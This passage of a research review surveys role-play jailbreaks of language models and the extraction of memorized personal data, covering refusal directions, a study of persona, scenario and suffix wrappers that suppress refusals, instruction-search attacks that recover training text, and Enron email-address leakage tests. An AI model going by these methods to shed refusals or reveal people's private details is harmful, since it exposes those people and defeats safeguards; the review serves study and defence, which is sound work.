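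Later tests suggest the same but rarely measure role-play separately. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they succeeded less often on the newer models overall. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the weakest of four kinds of attack on these two Claude models. The strongest, an automated search that revises its prompts after each failure, succeeded in only 5.02% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.52% on Opus 4.8.

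Resistance varies widely between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for jailbreaks that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It reports many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The resistant models may still give way to a good cover story. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a request presented as graduate-level research got past both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the study had only five conversations per model.

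*PersonaHate* (2026) compared more directly how often models refused to write hateful content with and without a persona. With a persona, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5% for GPT-4o mini, from 100% to 79.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 100% to 87.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. Each figure covers 3,400 prompts, but the study detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some replies not counted as refusals may have been harmless. The models were also small and no longer new when the study appeared.

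Ready-made role-play prompts have therefore lost most of the effectiveness they had in 2023 against the leading Claude and GPT models, but personas still reduce refusals on some cheaper models, at least for hate speech. None of these recent figures covers requests for a particular person's contact details.

### Why the same role-play fails elsewhere

Some of the differences between models come from training against role-play. Wei and colleagues tried four shared prompts on Claude v1.3. Three never worked, and the fourth worked on 3 of 32 requests. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude even refused a harmless control question inside these prompts, just as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1. Both systems evidently reacted to the form of the prompt rather than the question.

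Mismatched generalization explains this well. Anthropic's safety training had covered one kind of prompt, but each of the 32 requests still succeeded on Claude v1.3 with at least one other method. Claude 2, released a few months later, was the most vulnerable of the three models to Shah and colleagues' automated personas. Resistance to familiar role-play prompts apparently did not extend to new characters written for particular requests.

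The position of the persona matters too. One of the four shared prompts never worked on GPT-4 as a user message, but the same persona succeeded on 53% of requests as a system prompt. Either theory can account for this, because a model may give more weight to instructions in the system prompt, and developers normally describe the assistant's character there.

A model's capability has mixed effects on how easily it can be jailbroken. Simple role-play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, while prompts that combined several techniques worked only on GPT-4, the more capable model. *JailMeter* similarly reports that small models often fail to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and drift off topic. A failed jailbreak is therefore not always a sign of good safety training.

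The persona also has to suit the request. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT wrote campaign emails when asked directly but declined under a sexual role-play prompt, because politics was not part of the character's purpose. This is good evidence for the character account, though an instruction-following model might also decline because the prompt had told it to do something else. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse, that prompts matching a model's trained malicious character succeeded where direct requests failed.

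Shah and colleagues' personas were especially successful at producing xenophobia (96.30%) and disinformation (82.96%). A character can express a prejudice or invent a conspiracy without knowing any particular fact. Whatever persona it adopts, though, the model can give Odile Marsh's real phone number only if it has memorized the number and can connect it with the name. Jailbreaking need not damage this recall much. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbroken Claude models lost less on knowledge questions than on reasoning tasks.

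Wei and colleagues also tested two requests for personal information. None of the four shared role-play prompts worked on GPT-4 for either request, while a plain question worked for at least one of them. Two requests are far too few to show that role-play makes leaks less likely, and the researchers did not score the answers for accuracy. Still, a method that gets a model to give harmful advice may not help extract personal data.

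### Is "convincing" a fair word?

The common description of role-play prompts as convincing or tricking a model into answering fits some jailbreaks better than others. A false claim that a request is for academic research at least gives the model a reason to comply, much as it would a person. Requiring the answer to open with particular words gives no such reason, and neither does encoding the question. Typos don't make a prompt more convincing either, but they helped old prompts get past OpenAI's safeguard.

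Shanahan and colleagues argue that a prompt changes which character the model is likely to play. On their account, the model has no beliefs of its own for a user to change, and there is no "true authentic voice" behind the assistant for a jailbreak to reveal.

*Blind Compliance* (2026) prefers the language of coercion. It compares persona jailbreaks to coercive control in human relationships and argues that training on user ratings makes models vulnerable to it. This captures the way many prompts pile up orders and penalties, but pressure does not seem to be what makes them work in general. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in 11 tones, with no persona, and tested them on 16 models. Fearful, curious and kind wording was the most effective, and threats were among the least. (Their headline increase of 57 percentage points seems to count success with any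 of several tones. Averaged over the models, no single tone succeeded more than 14% of the time.)

It is more accurate to say that role-play makes a refusal less probable than that it convinces the model to answer. Saying that a model was convinced to reveal a phone number suggests that it knew the number, when it may have guessed. Some of the popular prompts that Shen and colleagues collected order the model to make up an answer if it does not have one, and Li and colleagues' staged conversation, which invited ChatGPT to guess, produced many wrong addresses.

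## What changes inside a model when role-play removes a refusal?

Researchers developed the competing-objectives and shifting-characters explanations mostly by comparing prompts with replies. With an open model, they can also measure the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the reply, and change them to see whether the reply changes. These experiments suggest that role-play often preserves a signal that marks a request as harmful but weakens its effect on the reply.

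### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of typically several thousand numbers that the next layer updates. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the prompt. A token's activation can carry information only about that token and the ones before it.

It helps to think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, and some directions correspond to a recognizable property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. To find a direction for harmful requests, researchers run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

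direction = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual requests, but the result may still reflect features that merely correlate with harmfulness in the chosen examples, such as topic or phrasing.

A direction in the model's activations may also have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, researchers add or remove the direction while the model runs on an unchanged prompt.

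### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, measured at the template tokens between the user's request and the model's reply.

Researchers found one direction in each model's activations that strongly affected refusal. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

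Removing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse, but their answers were no more accurate. It did little damage to their general knowledge. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of academic knowledge, down from 79.9%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell slightly but consistently.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak that didn't use role-play. They added a string of apparently meaningless text to the end of requests, which stopped a small Qwen model from refusing. The string reduced the refusal signal to about the level seen with harmless requests. It also made the model's attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, attend less to the request and more to the string. They tested one string on one model, so the result shows only that a prompt can suppress the refusal signal.

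The "single direction" of the title is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that their directions differed. Refusals on safety or content-policy grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model could not do or the user had not specified clearly. However, adding any of these directions to the activations produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

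Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents, which might be refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". The distinction matters for explaining jailbreaks. A model could answer a harmful request because its activations no longer represent the request as harmful, or because that representation no longer leads to a refusal.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token before the reply.

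The most informative cases were the harmful requests that the models answered and the harmless ones that they refused. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

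The template tokens contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the ones after the request, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%. Refusal rates fell less in the other two models.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

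Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed a test that would separate their effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions play different roles.

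They also measured both signals under three kinds of jailbreak. Meaningless strings and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes reduced the harmfulness signal too, so that the model represented the request as harmless. The study did not test role-play separately, but the templates are the closest of the three to it.

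The model's activations contain information that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but this information does not always determine the reply. Zhao and colleagues call this harmfulness signal the model's internal "belief", which is a less cautious description.

### Measuring the safety relay

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for the same separation under role-play. Their four role-play prompts, which they call wrappers, placed a request in an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400).

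For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. To give an invented example, "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" could be paired with "How do I get back into my own email account?" This matching makes it less likely that a difference in topic or phrasing will be mistaken for a difference in harmfulness.

Four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and the collection of requests. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four wrappers.

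The researchers use "safety relay" for the proposed link between the harmful–harmless difference in the activations and the decision to refuse. They measured this difference over the tokens of the request, and again over the template tokens that open the assistant's reply, before the model had written anything. Let **r** be the difference without role-play and **d** the difference with it. Their projection score is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

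score = (**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. A score of 1 means that role-play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and a score of 0 means that nothing remains along that direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that an activation had only two numbers.

| | At the request | At the start of the answer |
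|---|---|---|
| Difference without role-play, **r** | (4, 3) | (6, 8) |
| Difference with role-play, **d** | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |
| **d** · **r** | 2×4 + 4×3 = 20 | 2×6 + 0×8 = 12 |
| **r** · **r** | 4×4 + 3×3 = 25 | 6×6 + 8×8 = 100 |
| Score | 20 / 25 = 0.80 | 12 / 100 = 0.12 |

The score can fall because the difference **d** is smaller or because it points in a different direction from **r**. Both have happened in the right-hand column, where **d** is a fifth as long as **r** and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, so the score is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

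The real scores were much like these. The following table shows scores for AdvBench requests that the models refused without role-play, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | At the request, refusal removed | At the start of the answer, refusal removed | At the start of the answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
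| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No refusals kept |

The study's main finding is that when role-play removed a refusal, most of the harm signal remained at the request but little remained at the start of the answer. The signal there had mainly shrunk, to between 17% and 29% of its original length, though its direction had also changed. The pattern was the same on HarmBench.

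Chowdhury and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. When they let Qwen3 reason before answering, it still gave harmful answers to 91.1% of AdvBench requests under role-play, compared with 97.4% without reasoning. For Llama 3.1 70B, one wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, with a similar gap between the scores. Program-written role-play prompts also produced the pattern, so it does not depend on the four wrappers.

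Part of the contrast is unavoidable, however, because a model processes text from left to right. Instructions placed after the request can't change the activations at the request, so only the persona and the opening of the scenario could have weakened the signal there. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the scores do not isolate a failure to pass information along.

The last column is also a reason for caution, because role-play reduced the score at the start of the answer to 0.30 or less even when a model kept refusing. A weak signal can evidently be enough for a refusal, and the score does not identify the threshold. Some of the groups behind this column are very small (Llama kept refusing in only four cases under the academic wrapper), but the gap remained when the researchers excluded small groups.

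### Persona, scenario and suffix

The researchers divided each wrapper into three parts and tested all eight combinations. The persona gives the model a role and an assignment, the scenario places the request in a situation, and the suffix adds the task, rules and output instructions after the request. The table shows averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both collections and the four wrappers. The remaining replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers.

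| Parts included | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Each part of the prompt had little effect on its own. Adding the scenario raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 percentage points for a plain request, but by about 39 for a request that already had the suffix. A developer who tested the parts separately would badly underestimate the effect of the whole prompt.

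The persona had the smallest effect by itself, at about 4 points. The personas in this study were analysts, officers and other professionals, and none resembled the rule-breaking characters of popular jailbreaks, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that a prompt works by changing the model's character. The suffix had a large effect when combined with a scenario, which fits the competing objectives explanation well because the suffix contains most of the instructions.

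These figures depend on another model's classification of each answer as harmful or not, and that model marked about 16% of its labels as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects under the least favourable assumption about every uncertain label. Adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, still increased harmful answers, but adding a persona to both could have had no effect or even reduced them.

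A refusal rate is a poor substitute for reading the answers. In the table, the model refused almost as often when a persona was combined with a scenario as when a scenario was combined with a suffix, but the share of harmful answers was 15 points higher with the scenario and suffix.

### Reversing the change

If the weakened signal at the start of the answer matters, restoring it should bring back the refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by keeping the role-play prompt and adding the missing difference, **r** − **d**, to the activations. In the two-number example, they would add (6, 8) − (2, 0) = (4, 8).

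With the best settings on AdvBench, this repair restored every refusal that role-play had removed from Llama, under all four wrappers. It restored 92% to 100% of them in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5, depending on the wrapper. In Qwen3, it restored nearly all of them under two wrappers but almost none under the military one. In the reverse test, the researchers removed the original difference from plain harmful requests, and the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had refused before.

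These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers picked the best of many settings and tested them on the same requests they had used to calculate the differences. They then ran a stricter test on 258 AdvBench requests with settings fixed beforehand, although most of these requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project. This time they shifted the activations to undo the average effect of one part of the wrapper.

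In prompts without a persona, undoing the scenario reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, and undoing the suffix reduced them by 11 to 35. The results varied more in prompts that also had a persona, where undoing the scenario reduced harmful answers by 68 points in Gemma but had no real effect in Qwen3.

The edits clearly influence refusal, but their effect is not limited to harmful requests. Undoing the scenario also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Much of the apparent repair in Gemma may therefore be a general increase in refusals rather than a recovered ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

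A narrower edit in Llama 3.1 8B looked more selective. The researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in one layer with the output recorded without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. However, this role-play prompt had left only 14% of replies to harmless requests useful even before the edit, so the test could not show whether the edit preserves useful answers.

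Inserting the heads' output from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points, so the heads are not a simple switch. The researchers suspected that the heads respond to whether the instruction is to carry out an activity or only to analyse it, but rewording the instruction without changing its type also altered the results. They do not claim to have found the complete mechanism or shown that the edits work through the signal their score measures, so "safety relay" is best understood as a name for the pattern.

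### Personas as positions

The safety-relay study measured harmfulness and refusal but not character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped characters directly in three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 roles and recorded its average activation in each, which gave every role a position in activation space.

The roles' activations differed mainly along one direction, which was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, consultants and similar professionals were at one end, near the model's default assistant, and fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards were at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average activation across the roles.

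They also found that shifting base models towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists. This supports the idea that later training selects and refines a character the base model could already play.

Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question from a dataset by Shah and colleagues, who had automated the writing of personas. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the combinations, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the question alone. Shifting the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. As a possible safeguard, the researchers also limited how far the activations could move from that end, which cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in two of the models without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

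In most cases, the shifted models steered their answers towards something harmless instead of refusing. Llama, told to play an environmental extremist, suggested boycotts where it had previously suggested sabotage. The refusal direction, by contrast, makes a model decline even harmless requests.

Distance from the assistant only partly explains harmful behaviour. Models that had moved further away in one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

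A compliant persona probably affects refusal indirectly, through what later layers compute from it, rather than by pushing the activations in the opposite direction to refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the direction for a compliant persona and the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Direct cancellation would require −1. Both directions were also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis.

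### Harmful requests and personal data

These role-play experiments used harmful requests, such as questions about sabotage and cyberattacks, and did not test whether a model would reveal memorized personal data. As in Deng and colleagues' study, an invented answer could count as a success.

These results may not apply to requests for private data. A request for Odile Marsh's phone number contains nothing dangerous in itself, and whether it is harmful depends on who is asking and why. The model's activations may not represent the request as harmful, which would leave no harm signal for role-play to weaken. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. This gives some reason to expect that findings about refusal will apply to privacy more readily than findings about harm.

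In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that altering the activations of small open models could make them answer questions about public figures' private lives that they had refused. Some of the answers were true, which suggests that a model can refuse to give private information it has memorized.

A model may also refuse because it lacks the information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. Adding either one generally made models refuse more often, and which one was added affected the reason they gave.

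A refusal to give out a phone number could involve either direction, or both. If role-play suppresses only the safety refusal, the model might reveal a number it has memorized. If it suppresses the refusal that occurs when the model doesn't know the number, the model is more likely to invent one.

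## Why does skill at following instructions help an attacker reach memorized text?

Role-play may stop a model from refusing, but a persona gives it no information about Odile Marsh's phone number. An attacker who doesn't have the exact text that precedes the number in the training data can only describe the data they want, so the zero-shot threat depends on whether a model can recall memorized text from a description.

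The usual argument is that the training data remains in the weights after instruction tuning, that a description can identify it much as a prefix does, and that tuning teaches the model to act on descriptions. An attacker could then retrieve memorized text by describing it. There is good evidence that the data remains, but the rest of the argument is less certain, especially for private details.

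### Three ways to request one record

An attacker could ask for the phone number in the invented choir notice in at least three ways.

| Request | Prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim prefix | "Choir practice moves to Thursday. If you need a lift, ring Odile Marsh on" | Continue the text |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "Odile Marsh drives singers to choir practice. Her number is ____." | Connect the name with the number and put it in a new sentence |
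| Question | "Who can give me a lift to choir practice, and on what number?" | Connect the situation with the notice and pick out two details |

A base model is well suited to continuing the prefix, but it might follow the question with more questions, as in a quiz. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to answer questions and complete forms, so it should do better on those two requests, though it may do worse on the prefix.

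If *s* is the phone number, the three requests depend on three probabilities: P(*s* | prefix), P(*s* | blank) and P(*s* | question). The first can be high while the others are close to zero. Instruction tuning changes the model's weights, so it can raise or lower any of these probabilities, even if the phone number never appears in the tuning data.

### Plot summaries instead of opening words

The best evidence that a description can lead to memorized text comes from novels. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, divided 81 copyrighted books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They gave models only the summaries and asked for each excerpt 100 times. They measured the share of a book's words that fell in matching runs of at least five words, after removing phrases that were already in the summaries.

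The ordinary version of GPT-4o wrote scenes that fitted the plot but reproduced little of the books, with average coverage of 7.36% and no matching run longer than 26 words. The researchers then trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into the original text. After this training, the models reproduced over 80% of some books by other authors, with single runs of more than 460 words.

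Coverage is a loose measure, because 76.6% of the matched words in the books by other authors came in runs of only five to nine words. But some results are hard to dismiss, such as GPT-4o reproducing 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

The extra training did not include these books, so the models must have memorized them earlier. Liu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base model and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the tuned model. Training the tuned model on Murakami's writing raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Instruction tuning had therefore left much of the text in the weights but made it harder to extract.

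Summaries were an imprecise way to select a passage. In the further-trained GPT-4o, 39.9% of matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different excerpt of the same book than the one summarized. These excerpts tended to resemble the summary, and one passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. This might not matter to someone copying a novel, but an attacker who wants Odile Marsh's number will get the wrong person's if the model retrieves a similar record instead.

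The models probably didn't lack skill at following instructions, since GPT-4o could already write a scene from a summary. Liu and colleagues also trained models to expand summaries of machine-written stories, which taught the same task but led them to reproduce very little memorized text. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's. The researchers attribute the difference to the original training data, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. If they are right, the extra training taught the models a task and also made them more likely to recall text they had memorized.

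Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) give another reason for caution in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* They prompted three base models with prefixes from the training data and with ordinary sentences, then checked the output against each model's full training corpus. Near-verbatim recall, the share of a text that a model reproduces in long, ordered, almost exact blocks, was 4 to 57 times higher with prefixes. Even sentences chosen to resemble the training data produced much less recall than prefixes did. But the sentences did not request any particular text, so the results are better evidence about accidental reproduction than about attackers who describe the text they want.

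In Luo and colleagues' multilingual study, names and prefixes rarely led to the same email addresses. The largest mGPT model gave only three addresses in response to both, and two of those were Gmail addresses built from the owner's name. These were base models, so instruction tuning might have helped, but it can also make recall worse. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports that a base model scored 0.6836 on a test of listing facts, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681 through its chat interface. The base model's prompts included solved examples, and the facts were public, so this is only indirect evidence about private data.

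### Searching for a better question

*Alpaca Against Vicuna* (Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct argument that instruction-tuned models can reveal more than prefix tests suggest. The researchers used one language model to search for instructions that made another reproduce its training text.

They took a passage from the training data and treated the first third as the prefix and the rest as the suffix. GPT-4 turned the passage into an instruction. A smaller model, Zephyr 7B, then wrote 24 variations, and the researchers tried each one on the target model. They kept the variation with the best score and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The score was:

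score = α × overlap(output, suffix) − (1 − α) × overlap(prompt, suffix)

The first part rewards output that resembles the training text, and the second penalizes a prompt that contains that text. The weight α balances the two, and the researchers set it between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on the model, type of text and passage length.

Without the penalty, a prompt could get the highest score by including the suffix and asking the model to repeat it. With the penalty and α at 0.5, that prompt would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. A question that shares a tenth of its text with the suffix, but produces an output with an overlap of 0.4, would score 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

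The overlap measure is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Kassem and colleagues attacked Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, which are instruction-tuned versions of Meta's first Llama model, and tuned versions of two other open models, OLMo and Falcon. For the Llama family, they used 15,000 passages of 200, 300 or 500 tokens. They took these from a public reconstruction of Meta's training set because the original was not available.

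The following table shows ROUGE-L scores for Tulu 7B and its base model on 500-token passages.

| Type of text | Base model, prefix | Tulu, prefix | Tulu, best instruction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 26.3% | 24.7% | 36.3% |
| Scientific papers | 17.5% | 19.5% | 26.0% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 17.9% | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| C4 web pages | 19.6% | 12.8% | 20.7% |
| Books | 18.4% | 14.9% | 23.1% |

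The score rose most on code, from 24.7% to 36.3%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 35.9%, but according to its tables that is the average over all three passage lengths.) Gains were usually smaller for Vicuna, and the search did worse than the prefix for both Vicuna and Tulu on 200-token scientific passages.

### Why prefix tests make tuned models look safer

In the two prefix columns, Tulu scored lower than its base model on four of the five types. The last column suggests that at least part of this drop comes from the test, not from a loss of memorized text. The prefix test relies on the model continuing a document, whereas a tuned model has learned to follow instructions.

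The same problem is more obvious with email addresses. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) gave Llama 2 models the 200 tokens that preceded addresses in the Enron emails. They tested base models, chat models, and chat models they had trained further on mathematics.

| Model | Declined to give an address | Correct addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.07% | 0.72% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 77.11% | 0.00% |
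| Llama 2 7B, chat with maths training | 33.62% | 0.05% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.24% | 0.60% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 58.09% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat with maths training | 36.04% | 0.30% |

The chat models had probably kept some of the addresses, even though they produced none of them in this test. After maths training, which is very unlikely to have taught them anyone's address, they gave a few correct ones. Refusals can't fully explain the earlier failures, because the 13B chat model also got every address wrong when it did not refuse.

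A low score on a prefix test is therefore weak evidence that a tuned model has forgotten something. This does not show that tuned models leak more than base models. In their main comparison, Kassem and colleagues gave the base model an ordinary prefix and the tuned model the best of many instructions, so both the model and the amount of searching differed. They also ran a search on the base model by altering individual tokens of the prefix, but it barely improved the results. They state that their findings do not mean instruction-tuned models are more vulnerable.

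### What the search needs to know

Kassem and colleagues' main experiment gives GPT-4 the whole passage before it writes the first instruction, and the search needs the suffix to score every attempt, so this is not a zero-shot attack. An attacker who could run it would already have the data. The results estimate an upper bound on what a well-chosen instruction could recover.

The penalty does not remove every hint either. For Tulu on 500-token code passages, the best instructions overlapped with the suffix slightly more than the true prefixes did (12.9% against 12.4%). One target was a Java file from Apache Hive, an open-source data project. The search found a question that named the main class and several components, and the output's overlap with the file rose from 9.6% to 49.0%. Those names may have led the model to reproduce memorized text, but they would also help a competent programmer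 write similar code.

The researchers tried to make the attack more practical by building the first instruction from the prefix alone, and the results were similar. They also trained a classifier to predict which instructions would bring out memorized text, so that the search would not need the suffix. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 70%. This version still starts from original text, and the study did not test attacks that start with only a name or a general idea of what the training data might contain.

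ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of whether private data has leaked. Suppose the suffix is "ring Odile Marsh on 555-0142" and the model writes "ring Odile Marsh on 555-0199". The score is 80% because four of the five words match, but the phone number is wrong. An overlap of 36% in a passage of code could come from common phrases and standard formatting, without any long run being copied exactly.

To examine the role of memorization, Kassem and colleagues tested their method on books that were in the training data and books that were not. It scored 23.3% on the first group and 16.7% on the second. The gap suggests that memorization contributes something, but a model can evidently reach most of the score without it. They also tested a Llama 2 model from which other researchers had tried to erase the Harry Potter books. Overlap rose from 10.2% with prefixes to 23.6% with optimized instructions,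 but some of that increase could be plausible writing about familiar characters.

The optimized instructions also avoided refusals, although the search was not designed to do this. GPT-4 refused 13.65% of requests to continue a Harry Potter passage and GPT-4o refused 26.19%, but both answered all 300 of the optimized instructions.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Enron addresses

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a test much closer to what an attacker would do. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 3,300 of the names and email addresses that Huang and colleagues had prepared from the Enron archive. Huang and colleagues had left out the company's own addresses, which are easily guessed.

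Some prompts contained the email text that came before the address. Others gave the person's name, sometimes with the domain or solved examples for other people. The researchers tried four ways of wording the name-based requests, and the table shows the best result for each model.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding email text | 5.23% | 3.97% |
| Name only | 0.09% | 0.15% |
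| Name and one example from another domain | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| Name and five examples from other domains | 0.52% | 0.43% |
| Name and the correct domain | 5.01% | 21.28% |
| Name and one example from the correct domain | 30.85% | 32.71% |
| Name and five examples from the correct domain | 44.47% | 48.19% |

GPT-3.5 leaked more than GPT-4 when given the preceding text. When the prompt revealed the email domain, GPT-4 gave more correct addresses with most wordings. Without the domain, both models gave too few correct addresses for the difference to mean much. The best zero-shot results, 0.09% and 0.15%, are about three and five addresses out of 3,300.

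GPT-4, the more capable model, did better at answering requests but worse at continuing text. This seems to support the instruction-following argument, but Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorize more as well as understand the prompts better, and that GPT-4 may have trained on more emails.

But the high scores probably have more to do with guessing. When the email domain was known, GPT-4's best scores were 21% with no examples and 48% with five. Huang and colleagues' simple rule for building addresses from names had scored 16% and 47%, so with five examples GPT-4 did only about one percentage point better.

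With five examples from other domains, GPT-4 got the part of an email address before the @ sign right for up to 22.25% of people, but the domain for no more than 1.35%. Wang and colleagues count the first figure as evidence of memorization. But a model that had memorized an address should usually get both halves right, and only the first half can be guessed from a name.

The wording of the request made a large difference even when it contained the same information. When the domain was given, a request written as a plain sentence extracted 18.80% of addresses from GPT-4 but only 0.21% from GPT-3.5, which often responded that the address was unknown or unavailable. A request written more like a form to fill in raised GPT-3.5's rate to 5.01%. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 not to give out addresses when asked in full sentences. Testing only one wording can therefore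 seriously underestimate how many addresses an attacker could extract.

### Newer models know more of the addresses

More recent open models have done better without a jailbreak. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models for the Enron addresses of 200 real employees. They removed addresses that matched any of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname. They also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, to measure how often the models would produce a "correct" address that was not in the archive.

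The models were then trained on 1,052 factual questions with short answers found on Wikipedia, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the successful ones become more likely. None of the questions involved an email address. The table counts a person's email address as recovered if it appeared in any of ten attempts.

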